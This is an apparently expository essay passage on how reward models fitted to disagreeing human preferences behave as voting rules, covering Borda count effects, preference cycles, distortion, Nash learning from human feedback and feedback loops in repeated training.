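The cycle disappears when developers fit the scores, but the even split is lost before then if the labels are anonymous. No formula could tell from comparisons of A and B alone whether annotators were committed to opposite choices or simply indifferent. It would help to ask each annotator the same question twice and record who gave each label, since committed people would usually repeat their choice and indifferent people would often change it.

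### A hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people's choices depend on "hidden context", a reward model fitted to those choices ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and freedom to give each answer any score.

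The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates. (A small penalty on large scores, which the full proof includes, does not change this order.)

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets seven Borda points, blue six and green two, so training favours red, although a majority ranks blue first.

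Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Everyone ranks green just below red, so green is effectively a slightly worse copy of red, and including it makes red win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the failures that reward models inherit from the Borda count. It matters for repeated training because earlier models write many of the answers that people compare. A model that produces many weak variants of one answer can raise that answer's score.

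Annotators can also gain by misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If blue's three supporters pretend to prefer green to red, blue gets six points, green five and red four.

Comparisons also do not record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score. If 80 per cent of students lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 points, but the information loses four comparisons out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by their average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

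### Scores that contradict every annotator

The Borda count at least preserves unanimous preferences, but it requires a separate score for each answer. A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They tested two conditions. Arrow's Pareto condition requires that unanimous preferences prevail. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fitted reward produces that ranking.

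Linear rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, or with any of a wide class of similar methods, can violate both, even if each annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward.

The example below uses the three answers central to their proof, with detail and warmth as the features. Two-thirds of the annotators give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 2. The other third give detail a weight of −1 and warmth 0.5.

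| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Each comparison splits two to one, so the best fit puts B's score halfway between A's and C's. Scoring the answers on detail alone produces this spacing, so the fitted reward gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and warmth a weight of zero, although every annotator likes warmth.

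Suppose we then add a near-copy of each answer, with 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more warmth, and every annotator prefers each copy to its original. The new fit has weights of about 0.44 for detail and 0.05 for warmth, so it scores each copy slightly lower than its original.

Training can magnify a seemingly harmless error in scoring two nearly identical responses. If a language model keeps giving up warmth for detail at this rate, its score rises at every step, while every annotator likes the results less.

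Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions, based on Copeland's count of pairwise victories. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), also met them by weighting the comparisons unequally in the usual fit. These results concern fixed features, but many developers adjust the features and their weights together. This gives the reward more freedom than the example allows, but less than a separate score for every answer would.

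### How often cycles occur

Liu and colleagues used simulation to estimate how common cycles are. They randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6 per cent of these simulated populations had cyclic majorities, though this does not estimate the rate among real annotators.

They also proved that, with at least three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues misstate this result as depending on growth in the number of annotators. The theorem assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently, either with all rankings equally likely or from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than another. The cycle can be anywhere in the list. A cycle among three poor answers would count, but it would hardly matter to a model that never writes them.

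Many datasets cannot reveal cycles, because a cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt. For example, HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, offers only two replies to each conversation.

Dong and colleagues looked for misfit in data with more alternatives, including people's rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes. They divided a reward model's error into a part that arises because the model's features cannot distinguish some answers, and a part that arises because no scores fit the preferences between the answers the features can distinguish. If the features cannot distinguish A from C in the cyclic example, the cycle cannot be detected, because B wins exactly half its comparisons against the other two. As Dong and colleagues made the features more detailed, the first kind of error fell and the second rose.

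The second kind of error can occur even without a cycle. For example, if 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 69 per cent prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the scores fit badly.

Dong and colleagues also found that the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If more detailed features keep every distinction that the coarser ones made, a reward model can still produce the old scores, so the lowest achievable error cannot rise. Any increase must then have another cause, such as imperfect fitting, and does not show that ignoring disagreements is better in principle.

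### What the average user can lose

Even without cycles, a reward can lead to poor results for the average user. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by an alignment method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. They assume that each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that data is unlimited. A parameter β determines how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. At β = 5, someone who gains 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

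Suppose 30 per cent of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 70 per cent gain 0.2 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.30 for A and 0.14 for B. At β = 5, B still wins about 51 per cent of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward and the average user gets less than half the benefit A would have given.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2, or 2.5 at β = 5. For RLHF, the worst-case distortion is at least about β when training can change the language model freely. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which makes the size of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. With that limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. These bounds describe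 the least favourable populations, so a typical population may lose much less.

### When one score is enough

Supporters of a single score can reply that disagreement between annotators is mostly noise. If people are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, pooling their choices is a sensible way to find the answer. Ge and colleagues accept that this kind of fitting suits such cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this argument. If the variation in people's valuations is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank answers by average benefit.

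This is plausible for arithmetic, where a disagreement probably means that someone made a mistake, but less so for advice or style. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that annotators often differed over length, format, personal taste and whether the model should have refused a request. More careful annotators might still disagree on these matters. The sample contained only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often people disagree.

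### Keeping more than one score

Developers can pass on more information than a single score, but each alternative keeps something different.

| What the next stage receives | Can it show a cycle? | Can it separate an even split from indifference? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | no | no | Hides conflict |
| A distribution of scores per answer | no | sometimes, using comparisons with other answers | Does not show who disagrees |
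| One score per answer for each group | yes | yes, if the groups divide along the same lines | Requires known groups and a rule for combining them |
| A probability for each pair of answers | yes | no | Many more quantities to estimate |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the second option. Their method gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when people value the answer differently. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs by which reply was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The reward models had no information about which standard applied to which pair. In one version of the method, the features of the text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. In another version, the figures were 63, 53 and 41 per cent respectively.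 The percentages depend on the version, but both versions detected the mixture of standards, since the figure was lowest for the combined data.

The extra information was useful only when the next stage used it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the rewards on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

| Reward fitted to the combined data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
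|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its lowest 1 per cent point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule penalises answers on which the two standards conflict, but this method cannot detect a cycle. In the three-group example, each answer comes first for a third of people, second for a third and last for a third, so all three answers have the same distribution. Reversing the direction of the cycle would not change these distributions.

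A separate reward for each group would preserve the cycle, but developers rarely know which groups matter. Gölz and colleagues point out that developers cannot use the comparisons to sort users into groups if users are anonymous and each supplies only one comparison. Someone must also decide how to combine the groups' rewards, for example by maximising the average or by protecting the group that benefits least.

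Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another instead of scoring each answer. It then trains two language models against each other, each to write answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. Social choice theorists call the rule that selects such a mixture maximal lotteries. In the three-group example, the model gives each answer a third of the time, and in the colour example it always chooses blue.

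Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about β/2, even when developers limit how far training can change the model. But it does not always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues proved that if one answer beats every other by a majority, however small, the trained model gives only that answer. In one of their examples, the model always gives an answer that wins its three contests with 53, 52 and 51 per cent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a population of nearly equal groups, each with a different favourite and no preference among the other answers. If one group is slightly larger than the rest, both the Borda count and maximal lotteries always give its favourite. An alternative discussed in the paper is to choose each favourite in proportion to its group's share of the population. This keeps minority views in the output, but some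 users may get an answer that most people dislike.

Pairwise probabilities are also harder to estimate, because 100 answers need only 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs. The output is a mixture of answers instead of a ranking, so someone who sees only the trained model's answers cannot tell whether the variety comes from a cycle in the preferences or from indifference.

### When models supply the labels

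A reward model can label new pairs in two ways. It can always choose the answer with the higher score, or it can choose at random with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. Neither reliably reproduces the original disagreement:

| Original preferences | Human labels for A over B | Labels drawn at random from the scores | Labels for the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 split over two answers | 60% | 60% | 100% |
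| Three groups in a cycle | 67% | 50% | depends on how ties are broken |

If the response with the higher score always gets the preference label, a modest majority looks unanimous. Drawing labels at random according to the scores preserves the split, but it loses the cycle in people's preferences because the responses in the cycle have equal scores. A later developer who switches to Nash learning cannot recover the cycle from these labels.

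Model-made labels also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 1,000 people choose between A and B and 60 per cent choose A, the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, is about 1.5 percentage points. A reward model trained on those choices can produce 100,000 labels, and a developer who treats them as separate opinions will calculate a standard error of 0.15 points. All the labels come from the same 1,000 choices, so developers who pass them on should include a record of where they came from.

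A language model that labels pairs may make inconsistent choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a model's choices need not be random errors, because the model may switch between several consistent orderings. Pooling its choices into one ranking would hide those orderings, just as pooling people's choices hides groups with different preferences.

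### Training on selected answers

Repeated selection can remove minority preferences even if people supply every label and never change their minds. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A 60 per cent of the time. In each round, the developer draws two of the model's answers, keeps the one a person prefers, and repeats this to build the training data for the next model. If A's current share is p, its next share is

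p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are A, and the second covers mixed pairs that A wins.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are A | 50% | 55% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

After 20 rounds, B has almost disappeared, although 40 per cent of people still prefer it. Drawing half of each round's training data from the original even mixture prevents this, and A's share settles at about 55 per cent.

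Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, studied a similar process with two selectors. A model's owner first chooses which outputs to train on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. They assume that this material eventually swamps the original data. If some outputs are ideal for both sides, only those survive. If none are, the owner's choices determine what remains, and the public can only select among the owner's favourites. Falahati and colleagues also proved that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can have all three of these properties:

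- It keeps some outputs that only the owner likes best and some that only the public likes best.
- It gives both sides equal influence.
- It reaches the same result whatever data it starts with.

They tested the theory with points on a plane and with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the first test, they measured how far the points were from each side's preferred region and what fraction fell inside it. In the second, they measured average sentence length. When both sides wanted four-word sentences, the model's output converged on that length within ten rounds.

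These measurements show that the model's output became less varied, but they don't measure disagreement among people. The preferences were fixed formulas throughout, and no model learned from earlier labels how to label pairs. To find out whether disagreement shrinks, researchers would need to compare model-made labels with fresh human labels in every round.

In theory, retraining does not guarantee that conflict will fade. Dong and colleagues analysed a loop in which each reward makes high-scoring answers more common in the next round's data, and found that preference cycles can become more or less frequent from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the answers left in the data have the same score, so that the reward no longer ranks them.

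*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on a mixture of real data, each other's outputs, and outputs that people have selected. If each round contains enough real data, both models eventually stop changing. When a single model trains on its own outputs, adding more human-selected examples brings it closer to its users' preferences. With two models, adding more of these examples can move a model further from its users' preferences, because the first model's new outputs change the second, whose outputs then become training data for the first.
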